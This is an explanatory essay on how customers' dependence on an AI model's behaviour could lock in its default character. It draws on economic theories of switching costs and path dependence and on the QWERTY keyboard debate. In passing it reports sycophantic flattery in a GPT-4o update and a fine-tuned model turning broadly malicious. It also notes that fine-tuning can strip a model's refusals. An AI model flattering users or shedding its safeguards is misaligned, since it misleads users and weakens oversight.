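# How ecosystem dependence could lock in an AI model's default character and behaviour

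## Default behaviour and who can change it

Even without instructions on how to behave, a widely used AI model answers in a certain tone and at a certain length, refuses some requests, and agrees more or less readily with the user. Each of these tendencies is a *default disposition*, and together they make up the model's *default character*. Companies write software that relies on these tendencies, developers build agents on them (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself), and ordinary users get used to them. A *dependent* is any person, firm or program whose work relies on how a model behaves. Once a model has very many dependents, its developer might learn that a disposition is flawed and still find it too disruptive to change. How likely this is depends partly on where default behaviour comes from, who can change it, and who has a say when someone does.

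### How a model gets a character

A language model is a large neural network that predicts how a text continues, one word or word fragment at a time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet. This produces a *base model*, which has no character of its own and continues any text in the manner of whoever might have written it. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common in its training text.

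Later training, called *post-training*, settles the model into one character. OpenAI published the basic method in early 2022 as InstructGPT. Its researchers trained a base model on conversations that people had written as examples of how a good assistant behaves. They then hired 40 contractors to rank alternative answers, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model's answers more like the high-ranked ones. A descendant of that model became the first ChatGPT.

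Anthropic added an explicit stage of "character training" with its Claude 3 models in 2024. Anthropic's Amanda Askell, quoted in Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, says that staff write out a trait they want the model to have. The model then writes questions to which the trait is relevant, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait, without human ratings.

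Trained character is harder to change than character set by instructions. In 2025, Lambert, Sharan Maiya and two colleagues gave models personas by several methods and then prompted them to break character. The models easily dropped the personas set by instructions but kept showing the traits of the trained ones.

Training can also change more of a model's character than the developer intends. When Owain Evans's research group trained a model to write insecure code, its responses sometimes became malicious in general, including wishes for the destruction of the world and an invitation to Hitler for an imaginary dinner party. Understanding AI quotes Maiya's summary that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training" (*fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data). A developer who tries to correct one disposition may therefore disturb others, and these side effects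 will affect some dependents more than the correction does.

The large developers write *behaviour specifications*, which describe how their models should behave. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model's default character is how it actually behaves, which can differ from its specification. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not fully match the Model Spec, because training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches unintended behaviour, and cannot cover every situation.

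### What an instruction can override

Much of a model's default character can be changed on request. The usual way is through the *system prompt*, text that the developer or an application builder places before the conversation, normally hidden from the user. Users can also say what they want or choose a setting. ChatGPT has preset personalities, and Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists Friendly, Candid and Quirky among those that OpenAI added with GPT-5.1.

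OpenAI ranks these instructions in what it calls a chain of command. Its own come first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. Developers and users cannot override a small set of hard rules at the top, such as the one against helping someone build a bomb. The rest are defaults, and some are easier to change than others. Tone and style may change over the course of a conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks for that. A user who asks to be roasted should get what they asked for, despite a general default against abuse.

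People who don't know that a model has a default, or don't care enough to change it, get whatever the developer chose.

The meaning of "default" also depends on how people access the model. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* defines an AI system's character as its stable behavioural dispositions, and counts the system prompt and any filters around the model as part of the system. This definition makes sense for anyone who depends on a product, but it means that one model can have several default characters. A person using the Claude app gets the model with Anthropic's system prompt, while a company that calls the same model from its own software through the *API* (application programming interface) gets it without that prompt.

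### Four ways the behaviour changes

The easiest way to change a model's default behaviour is to edit its system prompt. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, then a ChatGPT model, to make its default personality more conversational (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). Anthropic revised the prompt for its Haiku 4.5 model the same month without giving the model a new version number. Such edits can be substantial. When Claude Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 around the start of September 2026, Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the two prompts and found a long new passage forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics or draw known cartoon characters. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, noted a smaller addition, an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly".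 Breunig reads it as a "hot fix" for a verbal tic that Anthropic either could not train out or noticed too late. The same revision removed an instruction not to foster over-reliance on Claude.

Few people notice edits like these unless they compare the texts, as Willison does with a daily script. Even the script misses some edits, because Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that it publishes only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. App users cannot keep an old prompt, but they can sometimes counteract the new one, for example with the style settings that OpenAI left in place in January. These edits do not reach API customers.

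A developer can also retrain a model and release the new version under the old name. OpenAI does this often. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone", in March it cut the teaser phrases that GPT-5.3 Instant tended to put at the end of its answers, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant less long-winded. The best-known case is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this was untruthful or against their interests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the company rolled the update back the following week.

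After an update that keeps the model's name, some users will sense a difference, and those who read the release notes will know what changed. App users cannot decline the update, but API customers can by calling a *snapshot*, a fixed and dated version of a model that stays available until the developer withdraws it. A customer who instead calls a name that moves between versions accepts every change in advance. For example, "chat-latest" points to whatever model paying ChatGPT users currently have. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company repointed it on 24 November 2026, will keep doing so regularly, and recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production software.

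Releasing a successor is the most visible change, since the model's name changes too. The right to refuse it depends mostly on who pays. When OpenAI moved the ChatGPT default to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In large organisations, someone other than the user may make the choice. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, each enterprise customer's administrators decide whether GPT-6 appears in their staff's chats. API customers can keep calling the old model.

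They can do so until *retirement*, when the developer withdraws a model from use, usually after notice. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations with it continued automatically on newer models. OpenAI has often retired a model from ChatGPT first and left it available in the API until later. It gives API customers a notice period in which to test a replacement, and may sell some of them dedicated capacity on the old model after the shutdown date. Customers who don't want the replacement can therefore mostly only delay the change, and may have to pay to do so. The exception is a model whose weights (the numbers that training produced) the developer has released for download, as OpenAI did with two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. A firm that runs its own copy of such a model can keep it for as long as it likes.

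### One refusal, followed down the chain

Several parties may stand between the developer that trains a model and the end user who reads its answers. A cloud host rents out access to the model. An application builder writes a product on top of it and, if the product is an agent, also writes the *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Someone else may train the model further to produce a *fine-tuned model*. A disposition that the developer sets passes down this chain, and what happens to it along the way depends on which part of the system holds it.

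Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable line open to the general public, refuses risky requests about biology or cybersecurity. Much of this refusal comes from safety classifiers, separate filters that monitor the exchange and can stop it, so it does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. Willison reports that Mythos launched with the same capabilities as Fable but without the classifiers. Anthropic can also make refusals more or less frequent. In September 2026 it cut interventions on medical and biology questions by 85 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

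The cloud hosts, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer the model with this behaviour, but the features they provide around it differ slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes a setting that automatically passes a refused request to an older Claude model. It works only on Anthropic's own API and one of the two Google versions.

The application builder has more options. When a classifier blocks a request, the builder's software receives a refusal signal with a category. The builder can show the user an apology, use the automatic fallback, write its own retry, apply for access to Mythos, or switch to another model. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Every option except the apology takes some work,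 and a builder who has done that work has code designed around a refusal that Anthropic may later relax.

Someone who fine-tunes a model also inherits its refusals, because training has put them into the weights. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. Its response to a question about where to buy steroids is "I can't help with that." Researchers fine-tuned it into sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions, and all of them still refused, each in its own tone. This example covers only one question and one small model, and none of the fine-tuning was aimed at the refusal. Someone who fine-tuned the model specifically to remove the refusal would probably succeed, and Forethought lists fine-tuning among the ways users can get around a model's character.

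The user at the end of the chain gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, and may not be able to tell which link caused it. They can do little except reword the request or switch products.

The ban on song lyrics applies much less widely. Anthropic wrote it into the prompt for its own apps, so a company that calls Claude through the API does not get that instruction, although training may have given the model a milder reluctance of the same kind. A disposition in the weights reaches nearly everyone downstream, whereas a prompt instruction affects only the users of one product and the developer can quickly delete it.

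### Character, capability and format

When one model replaces another, capability, output format and default character tend to change together, and complaints about the switch seldom separate them. Capability is what the model can do. Output format, taken broadly, is how software must structure its requests and how it can expect answers to be structured. Default character is what the model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Much of the evidence about the difficulty of changing models concerns capability and format, so it supports conclusions about character only indirectly.

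Anthropic's migration guide lists format changes under "breaking changes" and changes in disposition under "behavior changes". On most platforms, for example, a request that includes the older computer-use tool now returns an error, which is a format change. The changes in disposition include one seen at high effort settings in a coding product, where Fable 5.2 started helper agents to check its own work, which Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks. Those helpers can account for a large part of the bill. A format change stops the program at once, and an engineer fixes it. After a change in disposition, requests still succeed, so people who depend on the model find out from the bill or the quality of the work, if at all.

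Changes in capability and changes in disposition are not always easy to separate. Breunig discusses why many "skills", files of standing instructions for a task, produced poor results after Fable 5 arrived. One tester deleted a large part of a skill for making slides and got much better slides. Breunig suspects that the newer model followed detailed instructions more literally. That is a gain in capability by the usual measures, but it is also a new disposition, and it caused a *regression*, something that worked with the old version and failed with the new one.

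On 6 August 2026, OpenAI moved paying ChatGPT users from GPT-5.5 Instant to a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol, a single release that illustrates all of this. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) shows both models' answers to a San Francisco cyclist who wants to reach the beach after work without getting soaked. The old model answers "Probably yes", then adds bulleted notes on rain, wind and temperature, along with comments on coastal mist, clammy cotton shirts and dangerous surf. When told that the ride starts at 5:30, it repeats most of the forecast. The new model says yes, mentions the headwind, recommends a light layer, and answers the follow-up in a few sentences.

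That difference is one of character, since the old model could have been brief if asked. OpenAI also says, without giving an example, that the new model is more willing to offer a correction when simply agreeing would not help, which is another difference of character. It also reports that answers containing a factual error became 68 per cent less common on a set of financial, medical and legal prompts, which is mainly a difference in capability. A user who liked or hated the new model could have been reacting to any of these differences.

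OpenAI kept the retuned version out of Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming, saying it had optimised this version for everyday chat. From then on, the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two versions that behaved differently, the retuned one in chat and the earlier one in Work and Codex.

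## What lock-in means, and the argument that behaviour can be locked in

The argument that a developer could become stuck with a model's default behaviour comes from economics, although a developer that can retune a model's manner in a single release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, does not look stuck. Economists have long studied choices that are easy to make but hard to undo, and their terms fit AI models fairly well, with a few adjustments.

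### Switching costs, path dependence and lock-in

A customer faces a *switching cost* when changing sellers means repeating an investment that works only with the current seller. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, count equipment, the effort of learning to use a product, and psychological attachment among these investments. They cite an analysis that found households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any brand.

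People who depend on an AI model can face switching costs if they move to another model, or if they stay and have to adapt when the developer changes how their current model behaves. Economists mostly study switching between firms, but Farrell and Klemperer mention that IBM's customers faced switching costs between IBM's own computers until the company introduced its compatible System/360 family.

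*Lock-in* occurs when a customer or a whole market sticks with an earlier choice because switching would take too much money or effort. It comes in degrees, and Farrell and Klemperer write that it is "seldom absolute".

Lock-in can also arise from other people's choices. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side by chance gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it, and a small reward for changing sides would then persuade nobody. Arthur's formal model has two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers prefer A and half B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Suppose the first group values A at ten points more than B, and each earlier buyer adds one point to the technology they chose.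 Once B is more than ten buyers ahead, even people who prefer A will choose B, and so will everyone after them. The winner depends on which buyers arrive early, and it may be the worse technology in the long run.

This is *path dependence*, in which the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on what people want and what is on offer. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives three conditions that the economist Paul David set out in the 1980s. The parts of a system have to fit together, a shared technique has to bring increasing returns as its use grows, and investments have to be hard to reverse. AI models meet these conditions unevenly. Software written around a model's behaviour has to fit the model. But code is easier to alter than railway track, and one firm's use of a model brings little benefit to another, except through the prompts, tools and know-how they share.

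Ownership makes a bigger difference. Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can switch all their users at once. A developer can change its model for nearly everyone at once. If it keeps a flawed disposition, this is probably because the change would not benefit the developer enough, rather than because its customers failed to coordinate.

### Known to be worse, and still fixable

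Many things persist without anything having gone wrong. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence and complain that other economists use the weak ones to make the strong one look plausible.

In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Their example is a person who happens to part their hair on the left and does so for life. A model's habit of answering in bulleted lists might be like this, if customers have designed their pages around lists and paragraphs would have worked just as well.

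In the second degree, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse all questions about drug doses, and hospitals might build software around the refusals, before research shows that patients would have been safer with answers. If rebuilding the software would cost more than the answers are worth, keeping the refusals may be the right choice even if everyone regrets the original decision.

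In the third degree, people know, or could find out, that a better outcome is available and worth its cost, but they still don't get it. In the hospital example, the answers would be worth more than the cost of rebuilding, and someone could arrange the change, but the refusals would continue. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an outcome "remediable".

*Behavioural lock-in* means that a developer keeps a disposition despite its known flaws and a known better alternative, because changing it would cost dependents or the developer too much. This covers some second-degree cases, in which keeping the flaw is sensible. The worrying cases are third-degree, and they are much harder to establish, because someone would have to show that the fix is worth more than everything it costs, including the cost of arranging it. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, no better outcome was achievable if bringing the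 parties together was too expensive. Writing in the 1990s, they knew of no convincing documented case, and they rejected the best-known candidate, the QWERTY keyboard.

### What exactly is stuck

People who say they are locked in to an AI model may mean a version, a supplier, a disposition or a document. A firm that has tested its software against one snapshot depends on that version, but only until the supplier retires it. A firm that cannot cheaply leave Anthropic or OpenAI is in *vendor lock-in*, however much the supplier's models change. A disposition can outlast every version in which it appears, as flattery would if each new model in a line flattered its users.

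A behaviour specification can also persist, separately from the behaviour it describes. Its text might stay the same for years while training repeatedly fails to produce that behaviour, or a company might rewrite it without changing its models much. The developers do not present these documents as permanent. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI aims its Model Spec at most three months ahead, and that Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways.

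Showing that a disposition persisted requires comparing versions of a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for testing a model before and after a change on tendencies such as refusing harmful requests and accepting oversight. One judge rates both versions, so the judge's own biases cancel out. In the tests, a single overall score would have missed a change concentrated in a few tendencies. One model drifted by 30 percentage points at one dose of harmful training when it answered directly, but reasoning before the answer seemed to suppress the drift. A disposition can therefore look stable at one setting and not at another, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a model still behaves as it did.

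Amaral and Aschheim (2025) use "lock-in" in a different sense. In *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, they propose that a model's identity hardens during training, much as a person's does in adolescence. They trained four small open models to act as a "Cautious Scientist" and measured how steady their refusals stayed when prompts pushed against them. The steadiness score rose from about 17 per cent to over 80 per cent in one model. In another, it rose from about 47 to 64 per cent within 20 training steps, then fell back towards its starting level. This hypothesis concerns resistance inside the model, but a model that is easy to retrain could still be too expensive to change if customers depend on its current behaviour.

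*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" to mean that a population's false beliefs become entrenched as people and models learn from each other. This meaning is even further from the question of how a model's default character and behaviour could be locked in.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an "interpretive lock-in" that is closer to the lock-in of behaviour. Social scientists may use a model to label posts as "toxic", for instance, and the model's interpretation of that vague word then enters the dataset. Later researchers treat the labels as fact, and it becomes hard to reconsider what counts as toxic once routines depend on the answer. How a model interprets a vague word is one of its default dispositions. Researchers who need next year's labels to be comparable with this year's have a reason to want the same interpretation, even if they now think it is a poor one.

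### The argument in five steps

The case that dependence can lock in a disposition needs all of the following to be true.

1. Dependents rely on the model's dispositions, and not only on what it can do.
2. Changing a disposition imposes costs on them.
3. Some of those costs come back to the developer.
4. What comes back is more than the developer gains from the fix.
5. No cheap workaround would spare the dependents and still remove the flaw.

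Two papers give some support to the claim about reliance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists prompt libraries and test suites tuned to a model's behaviour among the things that make it costly to leave the big American developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds that a team building on a model gradually learns where it fails and how to get the best from it, and that some of this knowledge is useless with an unfamiliar model.

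Critics can reply that very little of this concerns dispositions. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts the strongest dependence in products built around a model's feature set, context window (how much text it can take in at once) or fine-tuning process, which are mostly matters of capability and format. The paper also notes that companies are adding software layers that let them route requests to different models. And a customer who cares about a disposition can often override it. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) include this point in what they call the core counterargument to their own view.

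That reply works well for tone and length, which people notice and specify, but less well for behaviour that nobody thought to specify. Forethought gives the example of refusals. Companies that call a model from their own software assume that it will refuse blatantly harmful requests, and they might have to add their own filters if it stopped. Some would learn only after losing the refusals that they had relied on them.

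Adapting to a change may also take little effort, and less over time. *Differentiation and personality in AI models* describes how its writer ran out of Claude Fable usage halfway through a project and handed the files to GPT-5.6 Sol, with a document describing the state of the work. Sol picked up where Fable had stopped. If moving to a rival's model is that easy, adapting to a new version of the same model should usually be easier. The writer had a harder time with work that was less well documented. Instructions distilled from long collaboration with Claude worked better with the writer's own accumulated context than with a colleague's. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that the effort depends heavily on how much of the working arrangement someone has written down.

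Even severe disruption to customers may not affect the developer unless they leave, demand discounts, need support or complain in public. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes customers in a much weaker position. Switching providers may require them to retrain models, rebuild workflows and teach staff again, while their current provider can use non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility and leave them with the risks. If customers absorb every change without complaint, the developer has no commercial reason to keep a flaw for their sake.

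Liebowitz and Margolis supply the main objection to the claim that the costs outweigh the developer's gain. They would argue that if a fix is worth more than it costs, those who stand to benefit will pay for it. In their example, two sites compete for a cluster of firms, and one would be better once many firms had moved there. The owner of that site can afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting firms, against 1,450 for the owner of the other, and so should win even from a slow start. A developer could similarly give customers a discount while they adapt and earn the money back from a better product.

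This works only if the developer can collect enough of the benefit. If a flaw mainly hurts people who are not customers, the developer cannot charge them for the fix. They may not even know that the model was involved.

Some flaws create little market pressure for a fix, and little software depends on them. MacAskill and Davidson point out that market pressure will hardly shape how an AI system behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are so rare. For the same reason, hardly anyone has built software that relies on what the system would do in one. A bad disposition of that kind could persist through neglect, but dependence would not explain it.

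Many customers can already use workarounds such as snapshots, settings and instructions to keep or restore the old behaviour. If the flaw hurts only the customer, these workarounds mostly solve the problem, since each customer can decide whether the better behaviour is worth the trouble. They help much less when the flaw harms others, because the customers who rely on it most will keep it and the people it hurts will be no better off.

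### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up and cover one year. Suppose 10,000 firms each pay a developer $20,000 for a model that drafts property valuations. The model is sycophantic and tends to accept whatever value the firm suggests. The developer finds a way to make it more independent. Each firm would have to spend $3,000 on new prompts, tests and staff guidance, and would gain $1,000 from better valuations. Lenders and buyers, who rely on the valuations but do not pay for the model, would gain $50 million between them.

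The fix is clearly worth making. It brings $10 million to the firms and $50 million to outsiders, $60 million in all, and costs the firms $30 million. (This leaves out the developer's own gains and losses, because most of that money only moves from one company to another.)

The developer, however, expects the fix to bring in $4 million from new customers and fewer disputes. It also expects to lose 5 per cent of its customers, which is 500 firms and $10 million of revenue. So it knowingly keeps a flaw it could remove.

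A firm paying $20,000 may leave over a net loss of $2,000, because if it must redo its prompts and tests anyway, it has less to lose by redoing them for a rival's model. If moving to the rival would cost $4,000, then before the change leaving was $4,000 more expensive than staying. Afterwards the firm is $2,000 worse off even if it stays, so the difference is only $2,000, and firms that already somewhat preferred the rival will leave. A developer might reasonably fear any change that makes all its customers compare suppliers in the same month.

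The result depends on how many customers the developer loses and on its profit margins. The developer's $4 million gain equals the revenue from 200 firms, so it should make the fix if it expects to lose fewer than 2 per cent of its customers. If serving a customer costs more than 60 per cent of what the customer pays, losing $10 million of revenue reduces profit by less than $4 million, and the fix pays after all.

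If the cost of adapting fell from $3,000 to $500, perhaps because the developer provided a good testing tool, and nothing else changed, each firm would come out $500 ahead. The total cost would be $5 million against the same $60 million of benefits, no firm would have a reason to leave over the change, and the developer would collect its $4 million. The flaw would no longer be locked in, even though it would be as harmful as before.

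In general, a harmful lock-in of this kind requires a fix that is worth more than its total cost but would still leave the developer worse off. This happens mostly because the fix benefits people outside the contract. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the lenders and buyers to notice that they could, in principle, cover the firms' net loss of $20 million and still be $30 million better off. But if there are many lenders and buyers, each can wait for the others to pay, a problem that Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge.

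A liability rule might get the developer to fix the flaw when outsiders cannot. If the developer were liable for just over $6 million of the harm, fixing the flaw would be cheaper than leaving it. The rule would also have costs, and if they exceeded the $30 million at stake, the flaw would be regrettable but not a failure under the remediability test.

### When customers cannot leave

Vendor lock-in can weaken behavioural lock-in, although people often cite evidence of one as if it supported the other. Suppose that moving to a rival would cost each valuation firm $15,000 instead of $4,000. After the fix, a firm would still be $13,000 better off staying, so practically none would leave. The developer would make the fix because it would collect its $4 million and lose nothing, while the firms would bear a net cost of $20 million.

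In the simplest model of the standard theory, set out by Farrell and Klemperer, a supplier can charge a locked-in customer almost as much as a rival's price plus the customer's switching cost. An unwelcome change in behaviour is much like a price rise, since the customer bears a greater burden for the same service, so a supplier with that power can impose one, up to a point. If it already charges as much as its customers will bear, even a small extra burden could drive them away unless it lowers the price.

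Vendor lock-in can still be harmful. The same developer could impose a change that saved it $4 million, cost its customers $30 million and helped nobody else. Lock-in may also weaken its reasons for fixing flaws. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents an economic model in which switching costs limit what buyers can do after they detect a problem, and so remove the market pressure on vendors to reduce harm. In the valuation example, some of the $4 million gain might come from keeping firms that would otherwise leave because of poor valuations. If those firms could not leave, that part of the gain would disappear. With nothing to win or lose, the developer might leave the flaw in place out of indifference, rather than because anyone relied on it.

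Behavioural lock-in is therefore most likely when customers have built a good deal around a model's behaviour but enough of them could still leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes the AI market in roughly these terms, with switching costs that slow customers but do not hold them if the difference in price or performance is large enough.

### Other reasons why behaviour persists

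Forethought's essay gives the broadest argument that today's model behaviour will carry over into much more capable systems, which may then follow rules written for weaker ones. It describes four kinds of inertia, only one of which comes from customers' dependence.

*Direct inertia* needs no human decision. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models generated and on what people say online about those models. Experiments suggest that tendencies can pass from model to model in this way, even when the data is filtered. Forethought expects that a developer could fairly easily train away a specific, noticeable behaviour, but that broad attitudes and goals could be harder to change quickly.

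*Institutional inertia* arises inside the company. Legal, technical and alignment staff, the leadership and others have agreed on the specification, and reopening that agreement takes time. The company may have designed its training methods around the existing approach. It has also seen the current behaviour in billions of conversations and knows roughly where that behaviour goes wrong, which it cannot know about a replacement. The specification's writers are also likely to be attached to it.

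*User-and-developer inertia* is the one that corresponds to the five-step argument. Users get used to a model's manner and boundaries, and outside developers write software that depends on them. Forethought thinks the software may matter more. It compares model behaviour to technical standards such as the HTTP status codes that web servers return, which are very hard to change because so many programs rely on them. The comparison is probably too strong. Unlike the meaning of a status code, a model's answers vary from one request to the next, so programs that use models already have to tolerate some variation.

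*Norm-setting inertia* comes from the public. If people know that the main AI models are impartial about politicians and about the companies that made them, a company that dropped this impartiality would face protests and might lose customers. Forethought thinks that this force mostly protects behaviour that the public considers good, and leaves open how strong it is. MacAskill and Davidson similarly suggest that people might come to expect AI systems to have ethical commitments, or to see them purely as tools, and that companies would then build what people expected.

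These forces can act together, but they are competing explanations of any particular case. Suppose a sycophantic disposition survives five versions of a model. If the cause is customers' reliance, customers should object when the developer proposes a change, and the developer should be more willing to make the change in a new product that nobody has built on. Better migration tools should also help. If the cause is the company's own reluctance, the disposition will probably appear in the new product too, and easier migration will make no difference. If the cause is public norms, much of the resistance should come from people who don't use the model. If the developer has tried several times to remove the disposition and failed, the cause is more likely to be direct inertia or some other technical difficulty.

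A developer might also keep a flattering version of a model because new users prefer it, which would be a reason to keep it even with no existing customers to protect. MacAskill and Davidson mention sycophancy as something that competition might encourage. Outsiders usually see only that the behaviour stayed, which is consistent with all of these explanations. A case for behavioural lock-in needs evidence about who objected to the change and what they would have lost.

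Forethought also says that the dependence argument applies only to the ways people already use models. The most important uses may not have begun, and nobody has yet built anything that relies on how models behave in them. For example, Forethought notes that models have no stable habits when dealing with people other than their users. A Claude model running a vending machine might give a stranger far too generous a deal, or drive a very hard bargain.

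This leaves developers considerable freedom, though perhaps less than it seems, because the same weights often serve both old and new uses. A disposition kept for existing customers will then carry over to the new use unless the developer trains a separate version for it, much as OpenAI did for chat with GPT-5.6 Sol.

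## Earlier cases of lock-in, and how some of them ended

The typewriter keyboard is the best-known example of a design that is kept because people are already used to it. Economists have argued about it for forty years, mostly over whether a much better layout was ever available. The evidence is firmer in three other cases. An internet security protocol and a programming language both eventually changed, while most employees at one company kept health insurance plans that had become worse than another on offer.

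### The keyboard and the typing trials

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY layout to around 1870, when a Milwaukee printer, Christopher Latham Sholes, kept rearranging the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but few people bought it. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. By the mid-1890s, some typewriters had no such arms, and some of these had a more sensible layout, with a middle row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. The makers of the machines with this layout nevertheless began offering QWERTY as an option.

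David attributes this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's layout. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Retraining a typist was getting more expensive, while fitting a different keyboard to a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers changed the machines to suit the typists.

August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a rival to the QWERTY keyboard layout in 1932. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the new layout's extra speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work. If so, offices passed up a large gain for decades.

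In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their magazine version of the argument, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), describes a Navy trial in which typists retrained on the Dvorak layout improved more than typists who practised on QWERTY. After 83 hours, the 14 Dvorak typists' average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 per cent, while the 18 QWERTY typists improved by 28 per cent.

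The Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised their measured starting speed and lowered their final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the change to the starting speed alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. The Dvorak group also typed slowly for people of their measured dexterity, so they had plenty of room to improve. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

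A later trial favoured staying with QWERTY. In the 1950s, Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for the General Services Administration. They needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. His trial was better controlled than the Navy's, but it had only ten people in each group, and it was designed to test whether existing typists should switch, not which layout beginners should learn.

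Later estimates mostly give Dvorak a small advantage. *How bad is QWERTY really?*, a review of the typing studies, describes a 1975 study that timed 22 people typing pairs of letters and calculated that Dvorak would save 2.6 per cent of typing time. In 2014 another researcher reduced the effect of people's familiarity with QWERTY by scrambling the words, so that 15 typists made the finger movements of Dvorak on an ordinary keyboard. Twelve of them typed faster this way than with similarly scrambled words for QWERTY, and the overall difference was about 5 per cent. A programmer who logged his own typing spent about an hour a day on it, so a 5 per cent gain would save him about 18 hours a year. If he needed the 100 hours of retraining that Strong's typists took, he would take more than five years to recover that time.

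David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that path dependence does not require an inefficient outcome, so the idea does not depend on QWERTY being a bad layout. He argued that when buyers' choices affect one another, economists have no grounds for presuming that the market picked the best option, and anyone who thinks it did should have to prove it. Sceptics often ask why an insurance company with 3,000 typists has not changed its keyboards. David answered that the company's decision shows only what is profitable for one firm when most typists already use QWERTY.

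This is a fair defence of the general theory, but it does not make the Navy's figure credible. David suggested in 1985 that firms would not pay to teach typists a skill they could take to another employer. But if a firm recovered the cost of training in ten days, as the Navy's figure implies, it would profit even from typists who left after a few months.

The sceptics also have some experimental support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. But people in a laboratory game have not spent years practising a skill, and in David's account that practice is the main obstacle to switching.

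QWERTY is still good evidence that a design can long outlast the reason for it. The jamming problem was disappearing by the 1890s, but the layout is still standard, even though anyone can now change a computer's keyboard settings for free. QWERTY is poor evidence that people will tolerate a serious, well-understood flaw for that long, because the alternative was probably only slightly better.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

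Unlike typists, who knew which layout they had learned, programmers often write software that relies on things they never noticed. They call this Hyrum's law, which Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum’s Law Mean for API Design?* credits to the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. The law is that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

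Suppose a service happens to return customers' names in alphabetical order because of the way it stores them. A programmer at another firm sees that the list is sorted and writes a program that relies on that order. If the service later moves to faster storage that returns the names in a different order, the program goes wrong, even though the service's owner never promised to keep the names in order.

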